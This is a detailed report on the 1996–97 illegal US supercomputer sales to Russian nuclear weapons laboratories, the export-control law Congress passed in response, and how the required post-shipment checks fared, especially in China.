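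Early press reports said the ministry had paid $7 million for its IBM system, but the Justice Department valued the two sales at about $2.1 million in total. The middlemen may have charged the ministry far more than they paid IBM. Still, the Justice Department's figure is more reliable, because the press reported the higher one before investigators had traced the sales.

The news alarmed members of both parties in Congress. *U.S. Supercomputer Sale to Russia Raises Alarm in Congress* (Odessey, 1997) describes an April 1997 hearing at which William Reinsch of the Commerce Department defended the 1996 rules. Duncan Hunter, the Republican who chaired the hearing, argued that the Russian or Chinese military could take over any computer that a civilian agency had imported. Ronald Dellums, the senior Democrat on the full committee, said the policy needed to change. Hunter's objection was serious,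 but both laboratories had bought their computers through commercial dealers and had not needed to take over anyone else's.

### What an exporter was supposed to know

The legality of these sales depended on what the seller knew about the buyer, regardless of whether the computer exceeded the 2,000-MTOPS threshold. GAO noted that the regulations defined knowledge to include "reason to know or reason to believe". A company could therefore break the law without being certain about the buyer, if the facts it had should have made it suspicious. Commerce could also settle the question by informing an exporter that a particular sale needed a license.

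The rule on nuclear use mattered most in the IBM case, because the individual machines were probably slow. The Arms Control Association put the 16-machine network at up to 10,000 MTOPS. If that figure is right, the rating formula implies each computer rated roughly 800 MTOPS, far below the 2,000-MTOPS threshold. A clerk checking only each computer's speed would have had no reason to stop the shipment. The subsidiary's crime was selling to Arzamas-16 when it had reason to believe the laboratory would use the computers for nuclear weapons work.

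Kelly told the Wisconsin Project that Silicon Graphics had not applied for a license because it did not know that Chelyabinsk-70 was a nuclear site. Diamond reported that the company had obtained a statement of the intended use and had checked that the buyer was not on the government's Denied Parties List of people and firms barred from receiving American exports. A Commerce spokesperson replied that this check was necessary but not sufficient. "The law requires the exporter to know the customer," the spokesperson said, adding that the company should have called if it was unsure.

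The Commerce Department had already identified the buyer as a nuclear weapons developer in a guide written to acquaint American exporters with Russian defense enterprises. The Federation of American Scientists' *Geographical List* reproduces the guide's entry for the buyer, last updated in June 1994. The entry appears under the name All-Russian Scientific Research Institute of Technical Physics and gives "Chelyabinsk-70" as an alternative. The military product line begins with "Development of nuclear weapons", and the civil product line is "N/A". Silicon Graphics' own statement about the sale gave almost the same name for its customer, so the company could have learned what the institute did by looking up the name, without access to intelligence.

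The entry partly supports the company's story about pollution. It lists civilian projects that the institute had started since the Cold War, including medical instruments and radiation monitoring equipment, and says the institute was interested in working with foreigners. So a request for a computer to study contamination was not absurd. But a genuine civilian project would not have made the institute a civilian end user, and officials at Commerce, Defense and Energy told the Wisconsin Project that machines this fast needed a license to go there. According to Silicon Graphics (1997), the stated uses included research on radioactive pollution and the safety of atomic power plants. Those uses should also have prompted questions, because they were strange for a buyer with no nuclear connection.

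The guide shows that Silicon Graphics could easily have identified the laboratory, which matters under the "reason to know" standard, although it does not prove that anyone at the company had read it. Other exporters had no trouble identifying the laboratory. Convex had applied for a license to sell to Chelyabinsk-70 ten months earlier, and Roger Grossel, an export manager at its parent company, Hewlett-Packard, said his firm would apply for a license for that type of buyer. Edward McCracken, Silicon Graphics' chief executive, came close to conceding the point in February 1997, when he said the company had made "errors in judgment" by "not asking the right questions", although he still believed that its exports to Russia had complied with the law.

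In practice, the knowledge standard depended heavily on the seller's diligence. Sellers risked losing a sale if they asked careful questions, but they could also ship without asking and later dispute what they should have known.

### How much the computers added

GAO estimated in April 1997 that Chelyabinsk-70 would have a capacity of about 9,000 MTOPS if it joined its new machines into one cluster. Other purchases Mikhailov had mentioned could raise the figure to about 14,000. If those were the IBM machines at Arzamas-16, which is in a different city, the larger figure is the two laboratories' combined capacity, not the speed of one computer.

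These numbers are rough. Diamond's article gave the four Silicon Graphics servers a combined capacity of just over 4,400 MTOPS, while the Wisconsin Project said each one could reach 4,400 with more processors. GAO's 9,000 for all four falls between those totals. The Arms Control Association's estimate of 10,000 for the IBM network would push the overall total well above GAO's 14,000. GAO made its estimate six months before the press learned that there were 16 IBM computers.

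By any of these figures, the purchases were a large step up for the laboratories. In a September 1996 review of known sales, GAO judged it unlikely that they had acquired any computer faster than about 3,500 MTOPS. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore told GAO that the Russians knew how to link slower computers into a more powerful system, but did not say whether they had done so. The new machines would have covered most or all of the performance range that the Energy Department estimated Russia needed for advanced and aging weapons.

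American officials feared that Russia would use the computers to design warheads more cheaply and quickly. Mikhailov said they were meant to keep the existing arsenal safe and reliable, but the Wisconsin Project reported that he also said Russia was still designing new weapons and would test the designs by simulation. Neither activity would have broken the test ban. John Pike, a defense analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, told Miller that Arzamas-16 was "their equivalent of Los Alamos" and that its IBM machines were powerful but nowhere near the best supercomputers, which cost up to $50 million each. No public evidence shows which programs the laboratories ran on the computers.

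### The penalties

IBM East Europe/Asia pleaded guilty on July 31, 1998. The court imposed the maximum criminal fine of $8.5 million, or $500,000 for each of the 17 counts, and Commerce added the maximum civil penalty of $171,000. The two penalties totaled about four times the subsidiary's revenue from the sales. Commerce also denied the subsidiary export privileges for two years but suspended the denial. In return, the subsidiary agreed to make no deals with nuclear or military end users during that time and to stop using certain license exceptions for fast computers. Authorities told Miller they believed this was the first time IBM or one of its subsidiaries had pleaded guilty to a criminal charge. Prosecutors said the parent company had done nothing wrong.

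The Silicon Graphics case took much longer: the company pleaded guilty to two felony charges on January 6, 2003, according to the Commerce Department's *Don't Let This Happen to You* (2003), more than six years after the computers left for Chelyabinsk-70. It paid a criminal fine of $1 million and a civil penalty of $182,000. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the civil penalty also covered illegal computer exports to Israel and missing reports on exports to China, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. A three-year ban on the company's exports to Russia was suspended on condition that it committed no further violations there. During those three years, the company could not use the computer license exception for Russia, and it needed the bureau's written consent to repair a machine for a Russian military or nuclear user.

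The fines were large compared with the value of the sales, especially for IBM. But neither seller lost its right to export, and Silicon Graphics was penalized so late that the computers were already obsolete. The prosecutions also did nothing to get the machines out of Russia.

### Russia's refusal to return them

The United States asked Russia to return the computers. Russia refused, and the dispute lasted almost three years. In February 1997, according to RFE/RL's *Russia* (1997), a Commerce Department spokeswoman said Russia had nonetheless offered to cooperate fully with the investigation. American investigators planned a trip to conduct interviews and collect documents.

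By autumn both governments were looking for a compromise. According to the Arms Control Association, Mikhailov suggested to the new US energy secretary, Federico Peña, that Russia could move the computers to non-military sites and run them under American monitoring. The State Department had insisted that Russia return them, but its spokesman, James Rubin, said on October 27 that transferring them to civilian use would be acceptable. He warned that a refusal to cooperate would endanger joint work with Russia and lead to tighter export controls.

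The Russian ministry's spokesman, Georgy Kaurov, said it had bought the equipment "through the usual channels without breaching any US export controls", as quoted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Controversy Over Russia Supercomputer Purchase* (1997). IBM said it had tried to recall its machines and had cut ties with the reseller when the reseller refused to help. When the subsidiary pleaded guilty the following summer, the prosecutor, Eric Dubelier, said Russia had still declined to return the machines despite repeated diplomatic efforts. A Russian embassy spokesman told Miller that officials believed the purchase was legal but were willing to talk.

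The United States and Russia reached an agreement on the 16 networked IBM computers in September 1999. Russia moved them from the weapons laboratory to an "open computing center" elsewhere in Sarov, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center*. The center was part of an American program to find civilian work for weapons scientists. By then the machines were about three years old, and President Clinton had already announced new limits that would let civilian buyers in Russia receive, without a license, computers faster than the whole network.

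It is unclear whether American officials ever examined the machines. In October 1997, Rubin said only that the government "believed" they were at the prohibited sites, and the Arms Control Association reported that the location of one of the IBM systems was unknown. Neither the Justice Department's account nor the Arms Control Association's reports describe an inspection at either weapons laboratory.

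Americans had a better opportunity after the move. Los Alamos had set up the Sarov center, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and Bill Richardson, Peña's successor, dedicated it in October 1999 and toured it again in August 2000. The Energy Department's announcement of the August visit, in the Washington File's *Richardson Tours Converted Former Russian Weapons Plant* (2000), says about 100 Russians worked there on projects such as oil and gas research and molecular modeling, but does not mention the IBM computers. The 1999 agreement, as reported, did not cover the 17th IBM machine or the four Silicon Graphics servers at Chelyabinsk-70, and what became of them is not publicly known.

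## What did Congress require in 1997?

Congress responded to the Russian sales with sections 1211 to 1215 of its annual defense bill, which became law on November 18, 1997. Companies now had to tell the government before sending a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country, and the Commerce Department had to check every such machine after it arrived. Some members had wanted to go further and require an individual license for all of these sales.

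### The debate over licensing

On June 19, 1997, the House voted 332 to 88 for an amendment by Floyd Spence, the Republican chairman of its National Security Committee, and Ronald Dellums, the committee's senior Democrat. Diamond's *Congress Considers Tightening Export Controls for Supercomputers* reports that the amendment would have required written government approval before any sale of a high-performance computer to a country of concern.

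In the Senate, Thad Cochran, a Mississippi Republican, and Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, proposed requiring a license for every Tier 3 sale between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS. They argued mainly that sellers could not screen buyers as the 1996 rules required, since a Chinese buyer might be a front company for the military (Congressional Record, July 10, 1997). Cochran thought American intelligence agencies were much more likely than a computer company to find that out, and that competition for customers gave sellers a reason to hurry. Durbin said the change would affect few sales (91 in 15 months, or 6.3 percent of exports of these computers).

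Rod Grams, a Minnesota Republican, and Barbara Boxer, a California Democrat, offered a substitute that left the licensing rules unchanged. It called for a GAO study and required Commerce to publish a list of military buyers and give exporters more help. Commerce had already started such a list, and Diamond reported that the department had publicly named two foreign organizations before June and 13 more on June 30. Cochran objected that a listed front company could dissolve and come back under another name.

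The two sides disagreed about how long a license took. Grams gave an average of 107 days, long enough for a customer to buy from Japan instead. Cochran replied that 95 percent of sales needing a license won approval within 30 days. If both figures described the same applications, the slowest 5 percent would have averaged more than four years, so the senators were probably counting different things.

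Opponents also thought 2,000 MTOPS was too low a speed to control. Christopher Bond, a Missouri Republican, picked up four pieces of candy in the chamber and said that each could hold a 650-MTOPS chip, for a total of 2,600. He had added the ratings, but the official formula discounts every processor after the first and gives 2,113, which is still above the limit.

Grams said that diversions were rare, with three in about 1,400 sales, and that licensing would not have caught them because a buyer could ignore the terms. But those three were only the known cases, and the government was still reviewing the other sales. His second point applies to a buyer who cheats after delivery, but in the Silicon Graphics sale a license application would have shown officials the name of a weapons laboratory before anything shipped.

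The administration supported Grams. Defense Secretary William Cohen and Samuel Berger, the national security adviser, wrote to the Senate majority leader that fixing a speed in law would keep officials from adjusting it as technology changed. Commerce Secretary William Daley said that single processors on sale in late 1995 rated 400 to 600 MTOPS, and that some exceeded 1,000 by July 1997. Ed Black, president of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, made a similar case for the industry in the group's *Don't Turn Back the Clock on Computer Exports* (1997), saying it would be "outrageous" to control technology that the government had found to be widely available two years earlier.

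The Senate adopted the substitute by 72 to 27, a result that CCIA called a "resounding victory" the same day. (Diamond gave the vote as 72 to 17.)

House and Senate negotiators then agreed on a text that kept the GAO study and the help for exporters from the Senate version. They gave five agencies the power to demand a license for a particular sale, rather than requiring one for every sale. Grams still thought this went too far. On October 30, according to the Congressional Record, he urged senators to reject the whole defense bill, saying that licenses took months and that American companies had already lost sales because of them.

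### What the five sections required

Section 1211 of U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (1997) required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before exporting or re-exporting any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. Commerce then had 24 hours to pass the notice to the Defense, Energy and State departments and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Any of the five agencies could object in writing within ten days. If one did, the exporter needed a license, even if the sale would otherwise have qualified for an exception. If nobody objected, the sale could go ahead.

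The President could change the 2,000-MTOPS threshold for notices, but the new figure could not take effect until 180 days after he had sent Congress a report justifying it. The report had to cover three subjects:

- how far other countries could supply computers between the old threshold and the new one
- all the militarily significant uses of computers at the new speed
- how those uses would affect US national security

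These requirements addressed the lack of a threat assessment behind the 1996 limits. But a six-month wait was long for an industry whose processors had roughly doubled in speed in under two years. HPCwire's *News Briefs* (2000) reported that the Senate voted 86 to 11 in July 2000 to cut the wait to 60 days.

The President could add a country to Tier 3 at any time, but removing one required another report and a 120-day wait. The law barred the removal of any nuclear-weapon state outside NATO (Russia and China). It also barred the removal of any country that had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and whose ratification was required for the test ban treaty to enter into force (India, Pakistan and Israel).

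Section 1212 dealt with past sales. Within 60 days, the President had to give Congress a list of every computer above 2,000 MTOPS exported to any country since January 25, 1996, with its speed, seller, recipient and licensing history. For Tier 3 and Tier 4 countries, the list also had to include the intended use and the government's own assessment of whether the buyer did military or weapons work. Officials therefore had to review judgments that companies had been making on their own for nearly two years.

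Section 1213 required the Secretary of Commerce to "conduct post-shipment verification of each digital computer" above 2,000 MTOPS exported from the United States to Tier 3. The word "each" ruled out checking only a sample. The requirement applied to computers exported on or after the day of enactment, November 18, 1997, whether or not they had a license. The notice rule did not take effect until February 3, 1998, so for 11 weeks companies shipped computers without giving notice, and officials would later have to find those computers. The section did not require checks of computers exported before November 18, including almost all those sold in the first 22 months of the 1996 rules.

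Section 1213 required the Commerce Department to report to Congress every year, listing each computer's destination, export date, intended use and user, and the result of the check. For any computer it had not checked, the department had to give "a detailed explanation of the reasons". The section set no deadline for a check and did not define what an inspector had to establish. It provided no money for the visits, no help in getting into buildings, and no penalty for a country that refused a visit.

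The 2,000-MTOPS threshold for checks was also harder to change than the one for notices. Section 1211 let the President raise the notice threshold after the waiting period, but section 1213 gave him no such power over the threshold for checks. When the administration announced higher limits in July 1999, GAO noted that Commerce still had to check every exported computer above 2,000 MTOPS.

Section 1214 required the GAO study of the security risks of selling computers rated between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, the availability of such machines from other countries, and the effect on American exporters. It also required Commerce to set up a way for exporters to ask about questionable buyers. Section 1215 listed the four congressional committees that would receive the reports.

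### How a notice worked

Suppose that in March 1998 an American company wanted to sell a 3,500-MTOPS server to a telephone company in China. The seller still had to judge first whether the buyer was civilian. If so, it sent a notice to the Bureau of Export Administration; if not, it had to apply directly for a license.

The bureau registered the notice and, within 24 hours, sent it to the other four agencies to consider whether to object. In its guidance, the National Security Council told any objecting agency to state whether the sale risked diversion to a military or weapons-related use or user. After the ten days, the company could get the result from STELA, the bureau's automated voice information system. The company could ship the server without a license if no agency had objected. An objection turned the notice into a license application, and the bureau confirmed this in writing.

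If the company shipped the computer, the rule announced by the Department of Commerce also required it to send the bureau a written report within 30 days of export. The report had to include specific information about the end user, accurate as of the report's date. Officials needed this information to arrange the post-shipment check.

### The first 938 notices

Exporters filed 938 notices between February 3, 1998, and March 19, 1999. The agencies let 828 of these sales go ahead and objected to 101. The bureau sent back the other nine, because the exporter had given incomplete information or because the sale already required a license. GAO's figures by country show large differences in how often the agencies objected:

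| Country | Notices | Allowed | Incomplete | License required | Approved | Denied | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 503 | 442 | 2 | 59 | 9 | 3 | 47 |
| Israel | 95 | 82 | 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Russia | 94 | 91 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| India | 39 | 18 | 0 | 21 | 6 | 2 | 13 |
| Saudi Arabia | 22 | 17 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| All others | 185 | 178 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 938 | 828 | 9 | 101 | 16 | 6 | 79 |

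The agencies objected to more than half of the proposed sales to India, about 12 percent of those to China and only 3 percent of those to Russia. Companies selling to known military or weapons-related buyers skipped the notice and applied directly for a license, which helps explain the low figure for Russia. They submitted 31 direct applications for Russia in roughly the same period. Commerce received 146 direct applications for all countries. It approved 53, denied 9 and returned 84.

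The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency objected to 59 of the 101 sales, Defense to 55, State to 14 and Commerce to 3. (Agencies sometimes objected to the same sale, so the figures total more than 101.) The Energy Department, which has the nuclear weapons laboratories, objected to none. It may still have had concerns, because Commerce told GAO that an agency would often stay silent if another had already objected.

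Most objections concerned buyers that might be doing military or weapons-related work. The arms control agency objected to 29 sales to Chinese telecommunications buyers, which its officials said had close ties to the military and could use the computers for command and control. The main reason for objections to sales to India was the sanctions President Clinton imposed after the nuclear tests of May 1998.

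The State Department also objected to three sales on foreign policy and human rights grounds. Two were to Chinese public security bodies, and one involved an intermediary in Serbia. Commerce disputed whether an agency could object for such reasons. The text of section 1211 better supports the State Department's position, since it requires an objection to be in writing but does not limit the reasons for it.

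Few of the 101 sales that drew an objection went ahead. Commerce approved 16 licenses, all with the same conditions. The buyer could not re-export or transfer the computer without the department's permission and had to follow a safeguard plan, a set of security and monitoring rules. The exporter had to confirm delivery and installation. Commerce denied six applications, including some for Chinese research institutes with reported military or weapons ties and some for Indian organizations working on missiles.

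Commerce returned the remaining 79 applications "without action", as it had done with the Convex and IBM applications in 1996. A return blocked the sale because an agency's objection had already established that the exporter needed a license. Companies could submit new applications, but a Commerce licensing officer told GAO that very few did. Commerce had no system for tracking these and relied on its officers to remember them or on exporters to point them out.

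Commerce returned some applications because the exporter had not supplied more information within 30 days. It typically wanted to know more about the end user, who would have remote access to the computer, or who would install and service it. Other exporters asked for their applications back because the customer had canceled the order or changed the computer's speed or intended use. Some exporters then responded to the objection by supplying slower computers, below 2,000 MTOPS, which needed no license and which officials were not required to check.

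### Nine buyers who already had a computer

GAO also compared the notices with unlicensed sales from January 1996 through September 1997. Nine of the proposed sales that drew objections were to buyers who had received high-performance computers in that period. Four of the nine were to China, four to India and one to an Israeli university that might have had links to weapons-related work. Commerce approved a license for one and returned the other eight applications.

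Commerce replied that the nine cases were only 2.61 percent of the exports made without a license before the law. GAO agreed that the share was small but said the cases showed that the notices were working and had identified suspect buyers.

Neither argument shows how often companies had misjudged their customers. The four Indian objections were based on sanctions imposed after the earlier computers shipped, so they are not evidence that the sellers had made a mistake. The other five objections were based on a suspected risk, not a proven diversion. But GAO's comparison could find only buyers who came back for another machine. A weapons institute that had bought all the computers it needed in 1996 would not have appeared in a notice or been included in the 2.61 percent figure.

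### The Defense Department's doubts

Cochran had argued that the government knew more about foreign buyers than American companies did. A November 1998 Defense Department study, quoted by the U.S. House Select Committee, suggests that the government may often have lacked this advantage. The department commented only on buyers it had information about and assumed that the rest were legitimate. According to the study, this was "probably true in most cases", but there was no way to verify that computers were not reaching the wrong users. No agency had objected to the 828 sales that went ahead, but these may have included many sales to buyers that no agency knew anything about.

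The study also raised a concern about who filed the notice. A foreign buyer could appoint a company in the United States to submit the notice and ship the computer without owning it. That company had to state only what it knew about the end use, so if the buyer had told it nothing, it could truthfully file a notice that was useless to the agencies. The Defense Department thought ten days was too short to check that such companies and their foreign clients had given accurate and complete information.

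Buyers could also get around the procedure by upgrading. A buyer could receive a computer below 7,000 MTOPS after an ordinary notice and later add processors rated below 2,000 MTOPS, which needed no notice. For example, under the official formula, adding two 1,000-MTOPS processors would raise a 6,000-MTOPS shared-memory server to 7,500 MTOPS. That was above the limit for civilian buyers, but the agencies would have reviewed only the original machine.

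Small computers raised a similar problem from the start. The 16 IBM machines at Arzamas-16 were probably each too slow to require a notice under section 1211 if a company had shipped them as separate computers. Only the older rule on nuclear end uses would have applied.

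## How many exported computers were checked?

In the first year of the law, American companies exported 390 high-performance computers to Tier 3 countries, and officials checked 104 of them, or 27 percent. China received almost half of the computers but let officials check only one. In the other countries, officials checked about half. In the second year, officials made more than twice as many checks, but companies also exported nearly 700 more computers, two-thirds of them to China.

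### Who made the visits

Special agents from the Bureau of Export Administration traveled from the United States to make checks, and commercial officers at American embassies and consulates made visits locally. According to GAO, the agents typically traveled in pairs for two or three weeks and visited one or more countries. They also looked into the buyers in pending license applications and explained American export rules to local businesses. In fiscal year 1998, teams made two trips to Russia, one each to Israel, Egypt and India, and none to China.

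The bureau had been sending such teams abroad since 1990, at first to Central Europe, long a route for diverting American technology to the Soviet Union. The agents were law enforcement officers who could carry guns and make arrests in the United States, but GAO noted in a 2004 review of checks on all kinds of dual-use goods that they could not conduct investigations abroad. They could ask to see a machine and question its owner, but Commerce had no authority to lead an investigation there and had to ask the Customs Service for help.

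Embassy staff had once made most of the visits. But according to the Bureau of Export Administration, its special agents carried out 330 of the 497 checks on exports of all kinds in fiscal 1999, and every trip they made that year included computer checks required by the 1997 law. The bureau had 103 special agents, who also investigated export violations inside the United States.

### The first year

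The law's first reporting year ran from November 18, 1997, to November 17, 1998. Commerce did not publish its full report to Congress because it contained companies' business information, but GAO printed the totals by country:

| Country | Exported | Checked | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
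| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| Egypt | 11 | 2 | 18% |
| Saudi Arabia | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 12 other countries | 16 | 5 | 31% |
| Total | 390 | 104 | 27% |
| Total without China | 199 | 103 | 52% |

Nearly all the unchecked machines in China had either arrived before the Chinese government agreed to any visits or lacked a certificate that it required for a visit. Outside China, 96 machines remained unchecked, mostly because officials had not yet got to them. Commerce planned to check 55 of these in the coming year and was waiting for embassies or consulates to act on requests for another 32, mainly in Israel and Russia.

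Of the other nine computers, two were never exported, two were on ships controlled by companies from countries outside Tier 3, three had gone on to countries where the law did not require a check, and two were under investigation. Without the seven computers that no longer needed a check, the rate outside China rises slightly, to 103 of 192, or 54 percent.

Even that figure probably understates the program's pace. Commerce usually allowed four to eight months for installation before asking for a visit. If companies shipped at an even pace, only between a third and two-thirds of the machines would have been due for a check by the end of the year. So outside China, officials may have been roughly keeping up with the checks that were due. The delay could also explain the low figure for Egypt, where a team made only one trip and would have missed any computer that arrived later.

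The 27 percent figure is for November 1998, although people kept citing it long afterward. GAO told the Senate in May 2000 that 104 checks had been completed "as of September 1999". But the Bureau of Export Administration's *Commerce Report* (1999), a January 1999 press release, had already given the same total and mentioned two further visits in China since the reporting year ended.

### What a favorable result meant

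Commerce told Congress that all 104 checks were favorable. A bureau official told GAO that a favorable check meant someone had seen the computer during a visit and found nothing inconsistent with the license or license exception. A check was unfavorable if the actual use differed from the declared one. Enforcement officials then decided whether the difference was serious enough to investigate.

The 104 computers that officials saw were not a random sample of the 390, so finding no diversions among them was less reassuring than it would otherwise have been. If buyers had diverted ten of the 390, a random sample of 104 would have missed all ten only about 4 percent of the time. The 104 included only one of the 191 machines sent to one country, and none of the machines whose owners or governments had refused a visit. More than half were at utilities, communications companies and financial firms,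 where diversion to a weapons program was less likely than at a research institute.

All 104 checks that Commerce counted were favorable, partly because of how it counted them. Commerce disclosed in its report to Congress that two computers sent to a distributor had ended up with a military buyer, in apparent violation of US export rules. Officials had discovered this through a post-shipment check they had not completed, so Commerce listed the two machines among the 286 it had not verified. If it had counted them, 104 of 106 results would have been favorable. The bureau reported the 104 visits in its January press release but left out the two diverted computers.

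GAO did not name the distributor, the buyer or the country. Its appendix lists the nine special cases under Israel (four), the United Arab Emirates (two), Egypt (two) and Russia (one), so if both computers were exported to the same country, it was Israel, the Emirates or Egypt. Neither computer was among the machines that Commerce recorded as exports to China.

This case is also the best evidence from the first year that the visits were useful. The distributor had already sold the machines, and Commerce might never have learned of the sale without the check. GAO told the Senate that post-shipment checks were important for detecting and deterring this kind of physical diversion.

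A favorable result also did not show what happened to a computer after the check. In its reply to GAO's 2004 review, Commerce wrote that a check was valid for an item's location and use "at one point in time". An owner could pass a check and sell the computer a month later. The 1997 law required a check of each computer but did not require repeat checks.

Later checks did not always meet the bureau's own definition. For the 2004 review, GAO read reports on 428 checks that officials made in eight countries of concern between fiscal 2000 and 2002. The checks covered many kinds of goods, including computers. Officials rated 82 percent of the checks favorable, but in 62 of those favorable checks, or about 18 percent, no agent had seen the item. In January 2003, for example, agents visited a Russian company that had imported thermal imaging cameras for demonstrations. All but one of the cameras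 were elsewhere in Russia that day, but the agents relied on the company's word and gave a favorable rating.

Commerce agreed that the checks GAO cited should not have counted as favorable and said that its new procedures, in place since June 2003, would classify them differently. Officials could already classify a doubtful check as "limited" if they could not account for the whole shipment, or "inconclusive" if they could not complete the check, for example, because the owner refused them entry or the serial number did not match. Nobody has shown that the 104 computer checks of 1998 had the same fault as the camera visit. A large server is harder to take on a sales trip than a camera, and the bureau said that officials had seen each computer.

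### Gaps in the exporters' records

Officials relied on exporters to tell them where to find the computers, but in 1998 GAO found that companies had reported incomplete information about end users. When a company listed the end use as "resale", as one did for several machines, the government did not know who would eventually own them, and an inspector had only the dealer's address to start from.

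The post-export reports required from February 1998 were supposed to fix this, but they had to be accurate only on the day the company filed them. By the time an inspector arrived several months later, a distributor could have sold the computer or its owner could have moved it. Such changes happened in lawful trade too, as with the three computers that had gone on to other countries in the first year. According to GAO's 2004 review, agents in India went to see a computer at one company and learned that the company had sent it to its office in another city.

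Of the 428 checks GAO reviewed, 24 percent took place at an importer's premises instead of the end user's, and officials rated more than half of these favorable. An importer can show that it received a shipment and produce an invoice for the next sale, but it usually cannot prove what its customer did with the goods. This matters because a violation can occur in the second sale, as it did in the 1998 distributor case.

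Companies also supplied the number of exports, which is hard to reconcile with the number of notices. Between February 1998 and mid-March 1999, agencies let 828 proposed sales go ahead without a license. Commerce counted 390 exports in the reporting year that ended in November 1998. GAO's report gives both figures without comparing them. The difference means that a large share of approved sales either had not shipped yet or never would, and officials depended on the exporters to tell them which. It is not evidence of missing computers, because the two periods overlap only in part, exports were rising, and customers cancel orders.

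### The second year

Exports of high-performance computers to Tier 3 countries grew by about 80 percent in the year to November 1999. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Increase in Computer Exports and Verifications* (1999), the press release on the second annual report, put the total at nearly 700, including 473 to China. Officials made more than 240 checks, 46 of them in China. The release gave the first year's total as 101 checks, three fewer than previously reported, and did not explain the change.

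The release also did not specify how many of the 240 checks were on computers exported that year. Some must have been on computers left unchecked from the first year, since Commerce had planned to catch up on them. Dividing 240 by 700 would therefore give a misleading rate for the second year, so the totals below combine both years. They use the original first-year count and treat "nearly 700" and "over 240" as 700 and 240.

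| | Exported, two years | Checked, two years | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 664 | 47 | 7% |
| Rest of Tier 3 | about 426 | about 297 | 70% |
| Total | about 1,090 | about 344 | 32% |

By November 1999, officials had checked roughly 70 percent of the computers outside China, and many of the rest had probably been shipped too recently to visit. In China, the number of checks rose from one to 46 in a year, but the country received more than ten times that many new computers in the same period.

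Reinsch, the Commerce under secretary, blamed the law. He said that Commerce did not have the resources to visit every machine, and that requiring it to try let the importing country "pick and choose which computers it permits us to see". He argued that if Commerce could request only the 50 most important visits, a refusal would be conspicuous. When it had to request hundreds, a government could allow visits to banks and postpone those to research institutes without seeming to refuse any. This is a reasonable point about China. However, China could also have refused a shorter list of visits, and changing the American law would not have given inspectors the right to enter Chinese buildings.

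Reinsch's complaint about wasted visits was better supported. The overwhelming majority of the second year's checks were at banks, telecommunications companies, insurance companies and railroads. The law required a check of each computer, so officials had to return to a customer whenever it bought another one. A second visit could show that the new machine had arrived, but it was unlikely to reveal much more about the buyer.

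The claim about resources is less convincing for these two years. At the rate Reinsch had given the Senate in 1998 (20 machines per six-week trip, for $30,000 or $40,000), checking 700 would have cost between $1 million and $1.4 million and taken about 210 weeks of travel, or a year's work for four people, eight if they went in pairs. This estimate leaves out preparation and paperwork, and losing eight of 103 agents would have seriously hurt other investigations, but checking all 700 was possible. Commerce told GAO in 1999 that the computer checks were taking resources from other enforcement work, but it could not identify any other check it had failed to make as a result.

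Officials also checked a much larger share of computer sales than of most other exports. In fiscal 2000 to 2002, Commerce approved 7,680 licenses for dual-use goods going to countries of concern and checked about 6 percent of them. Officials could choose which of those sales to check, and they concentrated on technologies that would most help a weapons program. With computers, they had less freedom to focus on suspicious sales.

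### After 1999

Public figures on computer checks largely stop in November 1999. Commerce sent Congress a third report on December 20, 2000, but *Export Enforcement*, a chapter of the Bureau of Export Administration's annual report for fiscal 2001, mentions it without giving figures. The third year's figures would also have been hard to compare with those for the first two, because many new exports no longer needed a check. In October 1999 Congress tied the threshold for checks to the one for notices, according to the Congressional Research Service, and in January 2000 that threshold rose from 2,000 to 6,500 MTOPS.

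The bureau's annual reports do give totals for exports of all kinds:

| Fiscal year | By agents | By embassy staff | Total | Led to further action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 330 | 167 | 497 | 26 (5%) |
| 2000 | 473 | 211 | 684 | 45 (7%) |
| 2001 | 516 | 173 | 689 | 156 (23%) |

These totals include checks on chemicals, machine tools and other goods, so they give only an upper limit on the number of computer checks. The jump in the last column is also hard to interpret. The Bureau of Export Administration used "further action" to cover investigations, license revocations and closer screening of later license applications. GAO counted only 81 unfavorable checks worldwide in fiscal 2000 through 2002, so most of the 156 cases in 2001 must have involved something less definite than an unfavorable result. Commerce officials told GAO that none of their closed enforcement cases had begun with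 a post-shipment check, although their database did not record how cases began.

In October 2000 the commerce secretary, Norman Mineta, announced the hundredth end-use check in China since the 1998 agreement. Most of the hundred were on high-performance computers, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *U.S. Completes 100th End-Use Check in China* (2000). Even if all of them had been, they would have covered only 15 percent of the 664 machines that China received in the first two years, a total that excludes exports in 2000.

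Officials had still not caught up by January 2002, when Michael Garcia, the assistant secretary for export enforcement, testified that the backlog of end-use inspections was about 700. The Congressional Research Service reported that figure in a passage about China, and it is close to the earlier count of 617 unchecked computers among those exported to China by November 1999. Garcia said the backlog included machines that were no longer fast enough to require export controls, but also that Chinese authorities had denied access to advanced computers with potential military uses.

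## Why did China refuse checks, and what did it agree to?

By November 1999, China had received more than 600 American computers that US officials were supposed to check but had not. The dispute began long before the 1997 law. American officials had sought visits in China since the early 1980s, according to the U.S. House Select Committee, and China had traditionally refused them, citing national sovereignty. In June 1998 it agreed to visits, but on conditions that the committee said made the agreement useless. A second understanding in 2004 improved access for a time. Visits later lapsed again, and in October 2022 the United States began to penalize companies whose governments prevented a check.

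### The sovereignty objection

Government officials normally need permission to do official work in another country. But American export rules applied to a computer wherever it went and whoever owned it, so a check in China meant an American official entering a Chinese organization's premises to find out whether it was obeying American law. A government that did not accept that American law applied in its territory had an obvious reason to refuse.

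GAO found that some American allies, including Britain, Germany and France, also did not let US officials make post-shipment checks, but their own officials made the visits and sent Washington the results. A government could therefore refuse American inspectors on grounds of sovereignty and still report where a computer was.

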